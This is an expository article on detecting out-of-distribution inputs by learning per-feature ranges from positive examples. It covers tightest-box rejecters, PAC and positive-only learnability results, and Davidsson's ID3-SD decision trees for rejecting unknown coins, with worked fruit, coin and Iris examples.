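# Learning feature ranges from positive examples to detect out-of-distribution inputs

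## Why a classifier needs to reject inputs, and how feature ranges let it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its developers usually fix the list of classes in advance, collect labelled examples of each, and run a learning algorithm that finds a rule for telling the classes apart. The rule then assigns every input to a class on the list, even if the input belongs to none of them. Khan and Madden's survey *One-Class Classification* (2013) gives the example of a classifier trained on fruits and vegetables, which will label a cat as one or the other. *Coin classification using a novel technique for learning characteristic decision trees* (Davidsson, 1996) points out the same fault in coin-sorting machines, where an ordinary decision tree assigns an unknown coin to one of the known kinds.

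In diagnosis, the error can be serious. Singh (2005) observes in *IC 2*, a technical report on a rule learner for classifying lung images, that learning a rule to tell one lung disease from others requires examples of every other disease that might have similar symptoms. Nobody can be sure of having collected them all, and Singh would rather the system give no diagnosis than a wrong one.

One remedy is to describe each class by itself. The learner uses examples of the class to set a lower and an upper limit for every feature (a measured property of the input, such as its weight). The system then rejects any input that falls outside these limits.

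### An example with two features

Suppose a packing shed sorts limes from grapefruit by diameter and weight. The training set has four limes, with diameters of 4.2, 4.6, 5.0 and 5.6 cm and weights of 45, 58, 71 and 94 g. It also has four grapefruit, with diameters from 9.6 to 12.3 cm and weights from 380 to 740 g. Diameter alone separates the two fruits, so a learner can use a single threshold of 7.6 cm, halfway between the largest lime and the smallest grapefruit.

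Now a tennis ball comes down the belt, 6.7 cm across and 58 g, and the threshold classifies it as a lime. A slanted or curved boundary would still place the ball in either the lime region or the grapefruit region, because the two regions cover the whole plane. Distance from the boundary doesn't show that an object is neither fruit, because a beach ball 40 cm across lies deeper in the grapefruit region than any grapefruit.

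A box handles the tennis ball differently. If feature *i* has lower limit *lᵢ* and upper limit *uᵢ*, the box is the set of points *x* with *lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ* for every *i*. The box is a rectangle for two features and a hyperrectangle for more. The tightest box uses each feature's smallest and largest training values as its limits, which for limes are 4.2 to 5.6 cm and 45 to 94 g. The system accepts an object if it lies in the box of at least one known class and rejects it otherwise.

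| Object | Diameter (cm) | Weight (g) | Threshold at 7.6 cm | Tightest boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 6.7 | 58 | lime | rejected |
| Billiard ball | 5.7 | 165 | lime | rejected |
| Golf ball | 4.3 | 46 | lime | lime |
| A new lime | 5.7 | 93 | lime | rejected |

The boxes classify the first two objects correctly and the last two incorrectly. The golf ball falls inside the lime box because it has the size and weight of a small lime. The new lime is a millimetre wider than any in the training set, so it falls outside.

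Boxes can also overlap. If the shed had sorted limes from mandarins, some fruit would have fallen into both boxes. Davidsson (1997), in *Integrating Models of Discrimination and Characterization for Learning from Examples*, proposed a two-step method that deals with this. It first discriminates between the known classes, then checks the object against a description of the chosen class alone. A monitor is a component that runs beside a deployed model and accepts or rejects each input or prediction. It can work in the same way, where the model supplies the label and the monitor rejects it if the input falls outside the box for that class.

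### Characteristic and discriminative descriptions

The threshold at 7.6 cm is a discriminative description of limes, meaning that it only separates them from the other class in the training set. The box is a characteristic description. It records what limes are like in order to exclude everything else, including classes that the learner never saw.

The distinction between characteristic and discriminative descriptions goes back to Ryszard Michalski, who developed the AQ family of rule learners with his collaborators, starting in the early 1970s. The term "characteristic descriptions" was already in the title of Dietterich and Michalski's 1979 review of methods for learning from examples, *Learning and Generalization of Characteristic Descriptions*. Michalski and Kaufman (1997) explain in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* that characteristic descriptions state the properties that members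 of a group share, while discriminant descriptions (the older form of the word) state properties that one group has and another lacks. They cite Michalski (1983), *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, for the full definitions.

Most rule learners produce discriminative rules because of how they score candidates. *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should be Preferred over Discriminative Ones* (Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh, 2024) shows this with six countries, three European and three South American. The condition "area below 184,000 km²" covers only the European three, Austria, Czechia and Slovakia. Conditions on median age and CO₂ emissions also hold for all three, but adding them would not change which training countries the rule covers. The score would stay the same, so the learner keeps the shorter rule. That rule then misclassifies Germany as South American and Uruguay as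 European.

Some learners even delete conditions they already have. *Selected Algorithms of Machine Learning from Examples* (Grzymala-Busse, 1993) describes a common simplification step that drops a condition whenever the shorter rule still covers no training example of another class. In a table of seven patients, the rule "high temperature and no headache means no flu" becomes "no headache means no flu". The shorter rule makes no mistakes on those seven patients, but it also covers people with any temperature, so the step has removed a condition that might have excluded an unfamiliar case.

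Longer rules can instead reject inputs that do belong to one of the classes. When Beck and colleagues combined all three conditions into one rule per continent, neither rule covered any of the four test countries (Germany, Kosovo, Albania and Uruguay). Because they wanted a label for every country, they assigned each to its closest rule, and all four labels were correct. A system built to reject uncovered inputs would have wrongly rejected all four, because three examples are too few to show how far a class extends.

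Authors disagree about what makes a description characteristic. Grzymala-Busse calls a description complete if it covers every example of its class, and consistent if no example also falls under the description of another class. Discriminant descriptions are both complete and consistent, while characteristic descriptions are "just as complete", meaning only complete. Singh, by contrast, writes that a characteristic description gives "sufficient conditions for class membership".

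Here, both definitions apply to all members, past and future. If a description is complete, every member satisfies it, so the system can safely reject any object that fails it. But a complete description may be too broad to reject anything, as "weighs more than zero grams" is for limes. If a description is sufficient, anything that satisfies it is a member, so the system can safely accept it. An object that fails a sufficient description may still be a member. For example, a description that fits only one particular lime is sufficient, but a system that used it would reject every other lime.

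A useful rejecter needs both properties, or nearly both. Singh goes on to say that the description should let a system identify all instances of the class and reject all instances of other classes, which requires conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. The tightest box is complete over the training examples by construction. It is also the smallest such box, which brings its conditions closer to being sufficient, but they still fall short, as the golf ball shows.

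### One-class learning and its errors

One-class learning means learning to recognise a class from examples of that class alone. Sometimes this is the only option, as in Khan and Madden's example of machine monitoring, where measurements of normal running are easy to get, but most possible faults have never happened and would be costly or dangerous to wait for. In *One-Class Classification*, a survey of methods for images, Perera, Oza and Patel (2021) distinguish one-class learning from outlier detection and open-set recognition. Outlier detection starts from an unlabelled mixture of normal and abnormal cases, whereas one-class learning assumes that all the training data are normal. Open-set recognition distinguishes several known classes from each other and from everything else. A set of boxes, one per class, does open-set recognition by combining one-class learners.

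In neural network research, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, and an in-distribution input comes from the same source. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs barely resemble them. Resemblance depends on which features the system measures. A golf ball is easy to tell from a lime by eye, but the two are very close in diameter and weight, so a golf ball is near-OOD for a lime classifier that measures only those features.

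A rejecter can fail by rejecting a member (an in-distribution input), which is a false alarm, or by accepting a non-member (an OOD input), which is a miss. In the table, the new lime is a false alarm and the golf ball is a miss. Khan and Madden call a false alarm a "false negative" and a miss a "false positive", but anyone who treats the alarm as the positive result will swap those names, so "false alarm" and "miss" are less ambiguous.

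The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the miss rate. A developer can estimate it by holding back some limes from training and counting how many the box rejects. Estimating the miss rate requires non-members, and the result depends heavily on which ones are used. This box would wrongly accept no tennis balls but many golf balls. A partial substitute, which Khan and Madden credit to David Tax and Robert Duin, is to scatter artificial outliers uniformly in and around the class. The share that the description accepts estimates how much of the feature space it takes up. Tax and Duin found the procedure feasible for up to 30 dimensions. However, this share can differ from the miss rate because real non-members are not distributed uniformly.

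Accuracy is a poor summary of the two errors, because a system that accepts everything scores 95% on a test set of 95 limes and 5 tennis balls. Many papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

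In the fruit example, let an object's anomaly score be the number of features on which it violates the limits of a known class, using the class that gives the lowest count. The billiard ball then scores 2, the tennis ball 1 and the golf ball 0. Of three fresh limes, the two inside the box score 0 and the wide one scores 1. This gives nine pairs of a ball and a lime. The billiard ball scores higher than all three limes, which counts as 3. The tennis ball scores higher than two and ties with one, for 2.5, and the golf ball ties with two and scores lower than one, for 1. The AUROC is 6.5/9, or about 0.72. The AUROC measures only the ranking, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold its operators choose.

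### Boxes beside other one-class methods

The best-known alternatives use smoother boundaries. Support vector data description (SVDD) fits the smallest sphere that holds almost all the training points. The one-class support vector machine separates the data from the origin with a plane placed as far from the origin as possible. Both usually use a kernel, a similarity function that lets the boundary bend around the data. Singh objects that the user has to choose the kernel, and that the results are sensitive to parameter settings in a way that is hard to understand. Khan and Madden add that SVDD becomes inefficient in high dimensions and tends to reject genuine members from sparse parts of the class.

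Finding a box's limits takes one pass over the data, and checking an input takes at most two comparisons per feature. Every rejection can be explained by the limit that was broken, such as a measurement of 6.7 cm where the limit is 5.6 cm. However, a box can't capture how features vary together. Heavier limes are also wider, but a box checks weight and width separately, so it accepts a pebble 4.3 cm across and weighing 90 g as a lime, although no lime is that dense. A slanted boundary would exclude the pebble. Beck and colleagues list being restricted to boundaries parallel to the axes among the main limitations of rule learning. Many small boxes can approximate a slanted edge in steps, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

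### Three design choices

Methods that use boxes differ first in how they set the limits. Singh criticises taking the minimum and maximum as static, because the user cannot control how far the description generalises beyond the examples. Setting the limits at the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation gives that control. For the four lime diameters, the mean is 4.85 cm and the standard deviation is about 0.60 cm, so two standard deviations allow 3.7 to 6.0 cm. If the developer sets the weight limits the same way, the box now accepts the new lime and still rejects the tennis ball. At three and a half standard deviations, the upper diameter limit is 6.9 cm and the box accepts the tennis ball too. Davidsson's tree learner ID3-SD sets its limits this way, assuming that feature values follow a normal distribution. Singh's IC2 cuts each range into intervals and discards the empty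 ones, which can leave a class with several separate ranges on one feature.

A second choice is which features to use. Diameter and weight suit fruit, but an image classifier's raw inputs are pixels, and a single pixel can take almost any brightness across many photographs of one class, so limits on pixels would exclude almost nothing. An alternative is to choose one layer of a neural network, the watched layer, and limit its internal values, which are the numbers it computes from the image. Perera and colleagues name two properties that good one-class features should have: compactness, which means that members of a class lie close together, and descriptiveness, which means that different classes lie apart. Compactness keeps the box small, and descriptiveness keeps other classes out of it. If the network was trained to separate known classes, limits on its internal values give a characteristic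 description of a class in terms of discriminative features. That training pushes the known classes apart, but it doesn't ensure that an unseen class will lie apart from them.

The developer must also decide how many violations it takes to reject an input. The strict rule rejects on one, which is reasonable with two features. But each additional feature gives a genuine member another chance to fall just outside a range, and a watched layer may have thousands of features. The developer can widen all the limits, or count violations and reject only above some number. Counting also gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, but it lets through an object with a single telling anomaly. If the shed required two violations, it would accept both the new lime and the tennis ball.

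## The tightest box: what positive examples alone can guarantee

The tightest box around four limes rejected a new lime that was a millimetre too wide. With more training limes, this would happen less often. A standard theorem from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning gives a number of examples that is always enough to reach a chosen error rate with a chosen probability.

From *m* examples with *d* features each, the learner sets the box's 2*d* limits, the smallest and largest value of each feature.

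### How many examples are enough

Suppose for now that a box *B* contains every member of the class and no non-members. Suppose also that the training examples and all later members are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution over *B*. The developer chooses ε, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and δ, the acceptable chance that an unlucky training sample leads to a higher rate.

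The proof divides the edge of *B* into strips. Start at the face of *B* where the first feature is lowest, and move inward until the strip behind you holds a share ε/(2*d*) of the members. Do the same from every other face. A box has two faces per feature, so there are 2*d* strips, and together they hold at most a share ε of the members. If at least one training example lands in each strip, every learned limit lies within its strip. Any member outside the learned box is then in one of the strips, so the false-alarm rate is at most ε. (If feature values repeat, a strip of exactly the right share may not exist. The proof then needs a small adjustment, but the result is the same.)

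What remains is the chance that some strip stays empty. One example misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/(2*d*). All *m* examples miss it with probability (1 − ε/(2*d*))^*m*, which is at most e^(−*m*ε/(2*d*)). The chance that at least one of the 2*d* strips stays empty is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), or 2*d* · e^(−*m*ε/(2*d*)). This is at most δ when

*m* ≥ (2*d*/ε) ln(2*d*/δ).

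For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Features | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 350 |
| 4 | 810 |
| 20 | 5,350 |
| 768 (a common layer width in neural networks) | 317,000 |

Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional examples than increasing accuracy. With four features, cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the number of examples required from 810 to about 1,440, while cutting ε from 5% to 1% raises it from 810 to about 4,060.

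The formula can also give a far larger number of examples than a particular problem needs, because the union bound adds up the strips as if they never overlapped. If 20 features were all copies of one measurement, two strips would cover everything, and about 150 examples would be enough instead of 5,350. Real features fall between copies and unrelated measurements, so each one adds some new chance of rejecting a member, and the size of that chance depends on the data.

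### Why the box has no misses, and when it does

The sample size affects only false alarms. If the class is a box *B*, misses can't happen. Every training example lies in *B*, so the learned limits never go beyond those of *B*, and anything the system accepts is a member. This holds for any number of training examples and any source of non-members, including an adversary who knows the learned limits. An ordinary classifier lacks this protection because its PAC guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied its training data.

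Few classes are boxes in practice, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds without that assumption, because the strips can be defined by the members' own feature values. For limes, one strip would cover the smallest diameters, up to a share ε/(2*d*) of all limes, and another would cover the same share at the largest diameters. So 810 limes are enough for four features whatever region limes fill, provided that later limes come from the same distribution. The guarantee might not hold for a shipment from a different orchard.

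The guarantee against misses no longer holds, because the box still accepts the dense pebble, which lies in one of the corners that limes leave empty. More training data can't remove those corners, since a new example can enlarge the box but never shrink it. If members filled a disc, the box would approach the square around it, and the system would wrongly accept the 21% of the square that lies outside the disc. The golf ball is a harder case, since any description that uses only diameter and weight must either accept it or reject a lime with the same measurements.

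Mislabelled examples also cause errors. One 9.6 cm grapefruit among the training limes would stretch the box far enough to accept both the tennis ball and the billiard ball.

### Closure: what the examples force

Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which usually gets the credit for PAC learning, described a different model, as Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* A PAC learner sees members and non-members, and its description may wrongly accept some non-members and reject some members. Valiant's learner saw only members, although it could also ask whether any object of its choice was a member (a membership query), and it had to produce a description that never accepted a non-member.

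Suppose a learner without queries starts with a family of candidate sets (a concept class), one of which is the true class. The candidates that contain all the training examples remain possible. An object is certain to belong to the true class only if every remaining candidate contains it. The set of such objects is the intersection of the remaining candidates, called the closure of the sample. A learner that accepts an object outside the closure risks a miss, because at least one remaining candidate excludes that object.

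When the candidates are boxes, the closure is the tightest box around the examples. It is itself a candidate, and it lies inside every other box that contains the examples. By the strip argument, it also grows to cover nearly all the members as more examples are added.

Half-spaces behave differently. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features. The closure of a sample is then its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take around the points. If the members' measurements all lie on a circle, the hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at the training points. A new member will almost certainly fall outside it, so the false-alarm rate is 100% however large the sample is. The learner can't safely extend the polygon either, because a straight line can separate any other point on the circle from all the training points.

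*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a similar example for convex classes in general. Nearly all of a class lies on a circle and the small remainder lies inside it, so the convex hull of any finite sample captures at most the remainder.

Membership queries solve the problem for half-spaces. With two features, the method of Hanneke and colleagues draws the hull and then, at each corner, extends the two edges that meet there and closes them off with a third line. This gives one triangle per corner, each containing the whole hull. At least one triangle lies entirely inside the true half-space. To find it, the learner asks whether the three vertices of each triangle are in the half-space, because a half-space that contains all three contains the whole triangle. In a packing shed, answering these queries would require someone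 to decide whether an object nobody has ever seen counts as a lime.

### Which families are learnable from members alone

The learner might do better if it were allowed a few misses. In this version of the problem, it still trains only on members, but it succeeds if its total error is at most ε on a mixture of members and non-members. In 1989, Mihály Gereb-Graus worked out which families are learnable in this sense when the learner may output any set.

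The answer uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a family is. A family shatters a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some candidate contains the points in the subset and none of the others. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

Boxes over *d* features have VC dimension 2*d*. They can shatter 2*d* points placed one on each side of the origin along every axis, because some box contains any chosen subset of these points and excludes the rest. They cannot shatter any set of 2*d* + 1 points. In such a set, some group of at most 2*d* points includes the lowest and highest value of every feature, and any box that contains this group also contains the remaining points.

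*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) states the classical condition that a family of candidate sets is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if the intersections of finitely many candidates form a family with finite VC dimension. The learner outputs the closure of the examples, which is the intersection of all candidates that contain them.

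Boxes pass because the intersection of two boxes is another box (or empty), so the larger family is no more flexible than the original. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, but they fail because their intersections include every convex polygon. Given any finite set of points on a circle, a convex polygon can contain any subset of them and exclude the rest.

The reason for the failure doesn't depend on geometry. Take a circle with many more points than the training sample can cover. If all the points are members, a good learner must accept most of those outside the sample. Now suppose one point is not a member, and every non-member the system receives is that point. The training sample looks the same as before, so the learner will probably accept that point, and therefore every non-member it receives.

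The same condition rules out a small extension of the box, in which a class may have two separate ranges on one feature, such as small limes and large limes with nothing in between. For any gap between neighbouring training values, some pair of ranges contains all the training values but leaves out that gap. The closure therefore contains only the training values themselves, and learning fails. A learner that allows gaps, as IC2 does, must also assume something about where they can be or how wide they are.

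Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, describe these results as largely negative because almost no interesting family is learnable from positive examples alone. They show that every family with finite VC dimension, including half-spaces, becomes learnable if the learner also has unlabelled objects from a reference distribution and anything rare in the reference is also rare in deployment. The reference need not match the deployment data exactly; a half-and-half mixture of deployment data and unrelated junk satisfies the condition. But the no-miss property of the box does not carry over. If the reference never included tennis balls and they become common on the belt, the guarantee no longer applies.

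### Learners that must stay within the family

So far the learner could output any set. A proper learner must output one of the candidate sets in the family, as a monitor must if its format allows only one lower and one upper limit per feature. This restriction doesn't change which families are learnable in ordinary PAC learning, but Ben-David and colleagues show that it does when the learner sees only positive examples.

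Their smallest example has three objects, 0, 1 and 2, and two candidates, {0, 1} and {0, 2}. Suppose every training example is 0. The closure is {0}, which would be safe, but it is not one of the candidates. A proper learner has to choose {0, 1} or {0, 2} with no evidence for either. If half of all later objects are non-members, and all of those are the extra object in the candidate it chose, its error is 50%.

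In 1987, Balas Natarajan found the condition for proper learners that may make no misses. The family must have finite VC dimension and contain the closure of every sample. He conjectured that the same condition applies to proper learners that may make a few misses. Ben-David and colleagues refuted this with a family consisting of {1}, {2}, and {1, 2, *i*} for every whole number *i* ≥ 3.

Suppose a long training sample contains many 1s and 2s and nothing else. The true class must be {1, 2, *i*} for some *i* too rare to have shown up. The closure {1, 2} is not in the family, so Natarajan's conjecture implies that proper learning is impossible. But the learner can pick *i* at random from a long list of *N* numbers. Any non-member that turns up later has at most a 1 in *N* chance of being the number picked, so the expected miss rate is at most 1/*N*.

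The general condition is called uniform exterior separability. A family satisfies it if, for every η > 0, there is a list length *M* that works for every sample that fits at least one candidate. This means one can list *M* candidates that all contain the sample, such that no point outside the sample's closure belongs to more than a fraction η of them. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a family is properly learnable from members alone if and only if it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension.

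For η = 0.05 and a sample of 1s and 2s, the 20 candidates from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 22} are a suitable list, because each number outside the sample appears in at most one of them. When the candidates are {0, 1} and {0, 2}, either 1 or 2 appears in at least half the entries of any list, so the condition fails.

Some families that pass are learnable only if the learner makes random choices. Random choice gives a weaker kind of safety than the box does, because anyone who found out which *i* the learner had picked could send only that object, and the system would accept it every time. Boxes don't require random choices, since the closure of any sample is already a box and the learner can output it directly.

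### When OOD detection is learnable

All of these results assume that the true class is in the family, which developers often can't assume in OOD detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies what is possible without that assumption. The detector is trained on in-distribution data, then tested on a mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs in unknown proportions. Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm's error approaches that of the best rule in its family as the training set grows, at the same rate for every pair of in-distribution and OOD sources under consideration.

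If any pair of sources is possible, no algorithm succeeds unless its family of rules is too small to offer a choice. This is because the sources can overlap, as when some limes and some golf balls have identical measurements. The best rule accepts objects with those measurements if golf balls are rare on the belt and rejects them if golf balls are common, but the training limes contain no information about how common golf balls are.

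Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even without the overlap. It applies to families that have finite VC dimension, can reject any given point, and can accept infinitely many points. Boxes on continuous measurements have all three properties.

This is consistent with the theorem about the tightest box, which assumes that the class fills its box. An example with one feature shows what can happen without that assumption. Let half the limes measure 4 to 5 cm and the other half 6 to 7 cm, and let half the objects on the belt be something else. If the other objects all measure 5.5 cm, a range of 4 to 7 cm accepts every one of them, for an error of 50%. The best single range covers one group of limes and misses the other, for an error of 25%. If the other objects all measure 20 cm, the range from 4 to 7 cm makes no errors. The training limes are the same in both cases,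 so no learner can choose the best range in both. The theorem's assumption rules out the first case, because every object between 4 and 7 cm would have to be a lime.

In a 2022 conference version of their work, Fang and colleagues conjectured that finite VC dimension would be enough if the family always contained a perfect rule. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a family in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule can reject two points. But any number missing from the training data might be the one to reject. Gereb-Graus's condition also excludes this family, since intersecting its rules can remove any finite set of points.

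Some results are positive, but each restricts what the OOD inputs can be. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable if the family has a perfect rule and finite complexity, and the in-distribution and OOD inputs together cover the whole feature space fairly evenly. A sizeable region with no training examples is then probably OOD, so the learner has a reason to reject it. Detection can also be learnable if there are only finitely many possible inputs. Stored images technically qualify, because each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are too many possible images for the result to give a practical sample size.

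Far-OOD detection is easier because every OOD input is assumed to lie more than some known distance τ from every in-distribution input. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector accepts anything within τ of a training example, so it never misses an OOD input. If the in-distribution region also has a known maximum width, they can say in advance how many examples are enough to keep false alarms low. Unlike a box, this detector can reject inputs that fall between groups of examples. But it needs a suitable τ, and no τ works if a golf ball has the same measurements as a lime.

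Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri give a partial answer for inputs that come close to the training distribution without overlapping it. Detection is learnable if the developer knows a limit on how quickly the probability density of either the training distribution or the OOD source can change from point to point. If the limit is on the OOD source, the developer can't check it using the training data.

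## Decision trees that reject unknown coins: Davidsson's ID3-SD

A coin-sorting machine measures each coin to identify its denomination. A decision tree can learn to do this from sample coins. The tree is a series of tests, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf with a label. ID3, Ross Quinlan's algorithm from the 1980s, builds such a tree from the top down. It picks the test that best separates the classes, divides the training examples by their results, and repeats the process on each group. It stops dividing a group when all its examples belong to one class or no useful test remains.

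If ID3 is trained on 1-euro, 50-cent and 2-euro coins, which are 23.25, 24.25 and 25.75 mm across, it can separate all three with two thresholds on diameter, at 23.75 and 25.0 mm, and then it stops adding tests. An American quarter is 24.26 mm across, so the tree classifies it as a 50-cent coin. The quarter weighs 5.67 g and a 50-cent coin weighs 7.80 g, but the tree doesn't test weight because diameter was enough to separate the training coins.

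### Limits at every leaf

*ID3-SD* (Davidsson, 1995) keeps the tree and adds a check at each leaf. It uses the training examples that reached the leaf to compute a lower and an upper limit for every feature, including features the tree never tested. It then attaches these limits to the leaf as a subtree. The subtree tests a new coin against up to two limits per feature and rejects it as belonging to an unknown class if it violates any of them. The quarter would pass on diameter but fail on weight.

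The added subtree can only keep a label or replace it with a rejection, so the extended tree gives no more wrong labels than the original, but also no more correct ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. If the machine returns rejected coins to the customer, rejecting a known coin is a nuisance, while accepting an unknown one gives someone credit for a coin that may be worthless.

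Each leaf has its own limits, so one class can have several boxes. British pennies were bronze and 1.52 mm thick until 1992, when the Royal Mint changed to copper-plated steel and a thickness of 1.65 mm. Suppose the training set contains both kinds of penny and a token 1.58 mm thick, and the tree separates the token from the pennies by thickness. The old and new pennies then end up at different leaves, each with its own narrow range. Without the token or something like it, there would be no evidence that the gap between the two groups matters, and both kinds of penny could share a leaf whose limits include the gap.

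### Two ways to set the limits

Davidsson's first method sets each feature's range from the smallest to the largest value among the training examples at the leaf. He calls the result a maximum specific description, because no narrower ranges would cover all those examples. It is the tightest box around the examples at a leaf instead of those in a whole class.

Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) had already added extra conditions to learned rules in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*. They studied rules that cover only a few training examples and cause a disproportionate share of a classifier's errors. They modified CN2, a rule learner that normally prefers general rules, so that it could keep all the conditions shared by the examples a rule covers. They wanted to reduce errors among the known classes, but the extra conditions also exclude unfamiliar objects.

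The second method, ID3-SD, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature at the leaf. The developer chooses a share α of members that the limits on one feature may exclude. If the feature follows a normal distribution, the limits are

μ − *z*σ and μ + *z*σ,

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that leaves α/2 of the distribution beyond each limit. For an invented coin with a mean diameter of 24.0 mm and a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, α = 0.01 gives *z* = 2.576 and limits of 23.74 and 24.26 mm. At α = 0.1 the limits tighten to 23.84 and 24.16 mm, and at α = 0.001 they widen to 23.67 and 24.33 mm.

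When the limits are the smallest and largest training values, the number of training coins determines how strict they are. If *n* training coins and one new coin come independently from the same continuous distribution, the new coin is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1. It falls outside the range only if it is the smallest or the largest, which has probability 2/(*n* + 1). That is 3.9% for 50 training coins and 1% for 199. A developer with 10,000 coins gets a range that excludes almost no members and cannot make it stricter. Under ID3-SD, the developer sets α, and more coins make the estimates of μ and σ more accurate without changing it.

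Using the standard deviation also reduces the effect of a stray measurement. Adding one 25.0 mm reading to 99 coins with the mean and spread above raises the largest value to 25.0 mm, but raises the upper limit at α = 0.01 only to 24.37 mm. This limit is still too high because the stray reading inflates σ by about 40%.

### The experiments, and a check on the Iris data

Davidsson evaluated both methods on the classic Iris measurements, a wine database, and new data from a coin-sorting machine. He concluded that control over the limits makes ID3-SD preferable "in many applications". In *Learning characteristic decision trees*, a conference paper that covers only the Iris and coin experiments, Davidsson (1995) makes the slightly stronger claim that this is true of "most applications".

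The public Iris dataset is small enough to show where the advantage comes from. It contains the petal and sepal lengths and widths of 50 flowers from each of three species. Setosa has much smaller petals than versicolor and virginica, whose measurements overlap. If ID3 trains on only setosa and versicolor, one threshold on petal length separates them, and the tree labels all 50 virginica flowers as versicolor.

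The table below shows the effect of adding limits to the versicolor leaf. We calculated the counts directly from the Iris measurements; they are not Davidsson's results. To count false alarms, we leave out each versicolor flower in turn, compute the limits from the other 49, and test the left-out flower against them. To count misses, we compute the limits from all 50 versicolor flowers.

| Limits | Versicolor rejected (of 50) | Virginica accepted (of 50) |
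|---|---|---|
| None (plain tree) | 0 | 50 |
| Smallest and largest value | 7 | 8 |
| ID3-SD, α = 0.1 | 17 | 0 |
| ID3-SD, α = 0.05 | 8 | 2 |
| ID3-SD, α = 0.01 | 3 | 8 |
| ID3-SD, α = 0.001 | 0 | 18 |

The simplest limits, the smallest and largest values, catch 42 of the 50 virginica flowers. ID3-SD at α = 0.01 also catches 42, with fewer than half the false alarms. At α = 0.05 it has one more false alarm and six fewer misses. On these data, ID3-SD offers better trade-offs and more of them, which fits Davidsson's conclusion.

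Someone still has to choose α, and in practice the developer could not fill in the column of misses without virginica flowers to test. Judged by false alarms alone, α = 0.001 looks best, but it gives the most misses of the four settings. The false alarm rate also exceeds α at the stricter settings (16% at α = 0.05), because α applies to each feature separately and a flower is rejected if any one of its four features fails.

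Withholding setosa instead would make the test much easier. The longest setosa petal is 1.9 cm, and the shortest versicolor petal is 3.0 cm. Even at α = 0.001, the lower limit for versicolor petals is about 2.7 cm, which excludes every setosa flower. Both methods could look perfect in such a test at settings that would accept a third of the virginica flowers.

A classifier that can reject an input may classify it correctly, classify it incorrectly or reject it. Hanbury and Nölle report all three outcomes for a program in a 2006 coin-recognition contest, which classified 9,724 of 10,000 coins correctly and none incorrectly, and returned "unknown" for the other 276. The program compared the directions of brightness gradients in images, so its results are not evidence that feature ranges work. A developer might still aim for a similar result, rejecting a few coins to avoid misidentifying any.

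### When the feature isn't normal

ID3-SD assumes that features are normally distributed when it converts α into limits, but real features may not be. For example, coins lose weight with wear and hardly ever gain any, so their weights have a longer tail on the light side. Limits placed symmetrically around the mean then tend to reject too many worn coins and leave unneeded room above the heaviest coins.

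A different problem arises when one leaf holds two groups, because the gap between them widens the limits. Suppose equal numbers of old and new pennies share a leaf, and thickness varies within each kind with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. The combined standard deviation is about 0.068 mm, which at α = 0.01 gives limits of 1.41 and 1.76 mm. Nearly all the pennies are between 1.47 and 1.70 mm, so using the smallest and largest values as limits would describe them better. Separate limits for each kind would be better still, at 1.47 to 1.57 mm and 1.60 to 1.70 mm.

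Even if the assumption fails, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the share of members excluded. For any distribution with a finite standard deviation, at most 1/*k*² of the values lie *k* or more standard deviations from the mean. Limits at 2.576 standard deviations, meant to exclude 1% of members, could therefore exclude up to 15%. To guarantee at most 1% for any such distribution, the limits would have to be 10 standard deviations from the mean. The coin with a mean of 24.0 mm would then have a range from 23.0 to 25.0 mm, wide enough to include several other denominations.

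Small leaves make the limits inaccurate even if the feature is normally distributed, because the learner has to estimate μ and σ. With 50 coins at the leaf, limits at 2.576 estimated standard deviations exclude about 1.4% of new members on average, close to the intended 1%. With five coins they exclude about 8%, so α no longer matches the actual exclusion rate. This is still better than using the smallest and largest of the five values as limits, which would exclude 33%. A standard deviation can't be estimated from one coin, so the learner needs another rule for a leaf that has only one.

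ID3 can easily produce such leaves because it keeps dividing the examples until each leaf contains only one class. If the training set contains both versicolor and virginica, separating the last few overlapping flowers takes extra tests, and each test reduces the number of flowers available for setting limits. Pruning the tree (cutting back its lower branches) gives larger leaves and steadier estimates. But a pruned leaf may contain more than one class, so the learner must set limits that cover either all its examples or only those of the majority class.

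### Discriminate first, then characterise

The leaf check doesn't depend on how the tree reached its label. Davidsson argues in both 1995 papers that the method can in principle extend any algorithm that learns from examples. In his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Agents and the Concept of Concepts*, Davidsson (1996) treats characteristic descriptions as a requirement for any autonomous agent that learns concepts, so he offers the method as a way to make any learning algorithm meet it.

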